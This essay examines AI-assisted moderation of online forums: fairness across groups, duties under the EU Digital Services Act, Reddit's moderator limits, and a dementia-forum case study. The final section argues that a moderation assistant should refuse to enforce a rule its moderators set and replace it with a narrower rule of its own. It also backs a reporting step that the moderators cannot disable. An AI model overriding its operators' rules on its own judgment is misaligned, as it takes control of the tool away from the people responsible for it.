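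An assistant can read every comment correctly and still enforce a rule unequally. Suppose a gardening forum bans politics. A woman mentions building a pond with her husband and nobody reacts. A man mentions his husband, and someone reports the comment as political. If the moderators usually accept such reports, a model that learns from their decisions will treat only the man's marriage as political. Asking the members to vote might not help, because the people affected are a minority.

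An assistant should aim for equally low error rates across groups, rather than remove the same share of each group's comments. In surveys by Haimson and colleagues (2021), conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than others did. The conservatives' posts had often broken the site's rules, while the transgender and Black participants often lost posts about their identities that the rules allowed or didn't clearly forbid. If errors come from a rule's wording, moderators should rewrite the rule. Publishing the removed comments would let outsiders check the removals, but it can hurt the same people again. *Moderating online content increases accountability, but can harm some platform users* (University of Michigan, 2022) describes a study of Reddit and Twitch in which visible moderation also drew attention to the offensive content.

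### What the law requires, and of whom

These problems are reasons to set minimum standards that no local rule can override. Some of these standards come from law and platform-wide policy. For example, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, Reddit announced in June 2026 that it would require age verification for access to adult content. Subreddits cannot vote to exempt themselves from such a measure.

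The European Union's Digital Services Act also regulates how platforms make and explain their decisions. Three of its articles matter most here.

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Terms that explain the platform's restrictions and its moderation tools, and enforcement that is diligent, objective and proportionate | All online intermediaries |
| 17 | A clear and specific statement of reasons for each restriction | Hosting services, with few exceptions |
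| 20 | A free complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision, in which software alone can't decide the outcome | Online platforms, except most small companies |

As Husovec explains in *Fair Moderation Process* (2024), the statement required by Article 17 must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contractual term it relies on, why the content violates it, and how to appeal. A link to the rules page wouldn't be enough. Software may write the statement, but the statement must mention any relevant use of automation.

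These duties probably don't apply to most decisions by volunteers. The Act defines content moderation as activities "undertaken by providers of intermediary services", and the provider is Reddit, not the moderators of r/AskHistorians. Reddit owes the author reasons and a way to complain if its employee removes a comment for harassment, but probably not if a volunteer removes a joke under a local rule.

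The line is less clear for Reddit's own AI. When Rules Hub removes a post, a volunteer wrote the rule and chose the penalty, but Reddit's software applied the rule to the post. A member could reasonably argue that Reddit took part in the decision. On the Fediverse, the volunteer who runs a server may be the provider. Husovec notes that the duty to give reasons covers even the smallest businesses. But the Act applies to services normally provided for payment, so it may not cover a hobby server with no income.

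*Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* argues that Article 14 could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and their users. Applying those rights to a volunteer's decision about a joke would be a large further step.

An assistant can give reasons and pass on appeals even where the law doesn't require it. This takes little effort once the AI drafts the message, and a study of 40 subreddits described by the University of Florida adds to the evidence that violations fall when moderators explain removals. But explanations and appeals are a limited safeguard, because the anorexia forum could send a polite, accurate explanation every time it deleted advice to see a doctor.

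### Limits on moderators

Reddit's Moderator Code of Conduct regulates how moderators behave more than what their rules say. Moderators must keep their community stable, set clear expectations, leave other communities alone and stay active. They may not take payment for moderation decisions. A secret rule would conflict with the duty to set clear expectations, but a harsh rule might not if it is published.

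Reddit's limit on moderating large communities took full effect on 31 March 2026. A person may moderate at most five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors, and only one of these may have more than a million. This makes it harder for one person to ban a critic from a dozen large communities at once, but it doesn't help members of a single badly run subreddit.

It also counts only people and leaves out the software they use. If 500 communities use the same model, a mistake in how it interprets dialect could affect all of them, even though each has different moderators.

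### The case for one policy

Some would go further and replace local rules with a single policy for the whole platform. Members would have only one set of rules to learn. The same comment would get the same treatment everywhere, and everyone would know that the company running the platform was responsible for a bad decision.

Members value predictability. Participants in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun debates on Reddit, wanted clear written rules and impartial moderators. One said that volunteers "have their own biases". But a single policy doesn't guarantee predictable decisions. r/ChangeMyView publishes detailed guidelines and explains most removals, yet its members badly underestimated how often moderators would remove comments. A company's policy must cover far more situations, so its wording may be even harder to apply.

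Equal treatment is a good argument for applying some rules in every community. Nobody should be able to publish a stranger's address just because the local moderators don't mind. But a company that treated insults identically everywhere would have to close r/RoastMe or allow the same insults in a support group, so treating people equally sometimes means considering what they agreed to when they joined.

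Accountability is the strongest of these arguments, because a regulator can fine one company far more easily than it can supervise tens of thousands of volunteers. Even so, central moderation is hard to check at scale. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms. Nobody can read that many, so outsiders must look for patterns and will miss most individual mistakes. A volunteer team makes fewer decisions, and its members may know the person who made them. A bad central policy also affects every community at once.

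A single platform-wide policy works best for preventing serious harm, protecting outsiders and guaranteeing a fair process. Local rules are better for deciding what is on topic, how blunt people may be and what counts as a good answer. The hardest cases involve both kinds of concern, such as a local civility rule that mainly penalizes speakers of one dialect. In these cases, the platform should be able to require the community to correct its rule without writing the new one itself.

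### Whether members can simply leave

Defenders of local rules often reply that unhappy members can go elsewhere. Koshy and colleagues cite the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who argued that separate communities let people "agree to disagree" about moderation. This sometimes works, as with two cycling subreddits Weld describes, r/cycling (1.4 million members) and r/bicycling (1.2 million). One has a single moderator and the other has thirteen, and their rules differ, so a cyclist who dislikes one can try the other.

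Bluesky makes one kind of leaving even easier. Independent groups can run labelling services that mark posts as, for example, "rude" or "spoiler". Users choose which services to subscribe to, and whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. Blacksky runs a service that focuses on harassment of Black users. A subscriber who finds a service too strict can drop it in seconds and keep the same account, posts and followers. Users of the official app can't opt out of Bluesky's own moderation, which sets minimum standards.

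Labels can't do everything that moderators do. If a user hides a cruel post about themselves with a label, everyone who doesn't use that label still sees it. Labels also couldn't easily recreate r/AskHistorians, because readers who ignored them would keep upvoting quick answers and jokes.

Leaving a whole community is harder, because one person who moves to an empty forum gains nothing, so each member waits for the others to go first. The people who most need a community may also have the fewest alternatives. A cyclist has two large subreddits to choose from, but someone with a rare disease may have only one group in their language. If every rival forum uses the same AI, leaving won't help a member whose dialect it misreads.

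### When a support forum bans criticism of its moderators

Suppose a forum for people caring for relatives with dementia tells its assistant to remove all criticism of its moderators. The moderators may have a decent reason. Someone who comes for help at three in the morning shouldn't have to scroll through a 200-comment quarrel about a ban. But the rule would cover all of these comments:

- "The mods deleted my question about care homes and won't tell me why."
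- "The mods are brain-dead losers."
- "One of the mods keeps messaging me to ask for money."
- "The mods here are too strict. There's a friendlier group on another site."

What the assistant should do depends on whose authority it accepts.

| View | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Serve the moderators | Removes all four |
| Follow the members | Asks them first, and removes only what they agree to ban |
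| Apply one platform-wide policy | Removes the insult if it breaks the policy, and leaves the rest |
| Rely on members' freedom to leave | Leaves up at least the complaint, the accusation and the link to another group |
| Follow local rules above a minimum standard | Removes the insult, moves the complaint to a separate thread, sends the accusation to the platform and leaves the link up |

Members' freedom to leave does less to justify the moderators' conduct than the moderators might expect. Members can't make an informed decision about leaving if they never see the complaints or learn that another group exists. A member vote has a similar weakness, since members would judge the moderators' conduct after seeing only what the moderators allowed.

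The last approach is the best because it gives the moderators most of what they could reasonably want. The assistant should decline to enforce the blanket ban, explain why to the whole team and suggest a narrower rule: "Take complaints about moderation to the monthly thread or modmail. Don't insult moderators." It can then enforce that rule along with the forum's other rules. It shouldn't pretend to accept the ban and quietly ignore it, because the moderators need to know what their tool is doing.

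Moderators could still delete the criticism by hand or set AutoModerator to catch the word "mods". It is hard to tell how often they do this. In a sample of 100 subreddits, Weld and colleagues found that the average community removed 102 items that didn't mention moderators for each one that did. The researchers call such removals extremely rare, but few comments mention moderators in the first place. Suppose 100 of a forum's 100,000 comments mention moderators and the team removes 5,000 comments in all. At that ratio, the team would have removed about 49 of the 100 comments that mention moderators.

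The accusation about money needs the most care because it could name an innocent volunteer, or it could be true and the accused moderator may be the one who reads the review queue. The assistant could reasonably hide the name while someone checks the claim, but it should send the full comment to the platform and tell the author it has done so. No one on the forum's team should be able to switch that step off.
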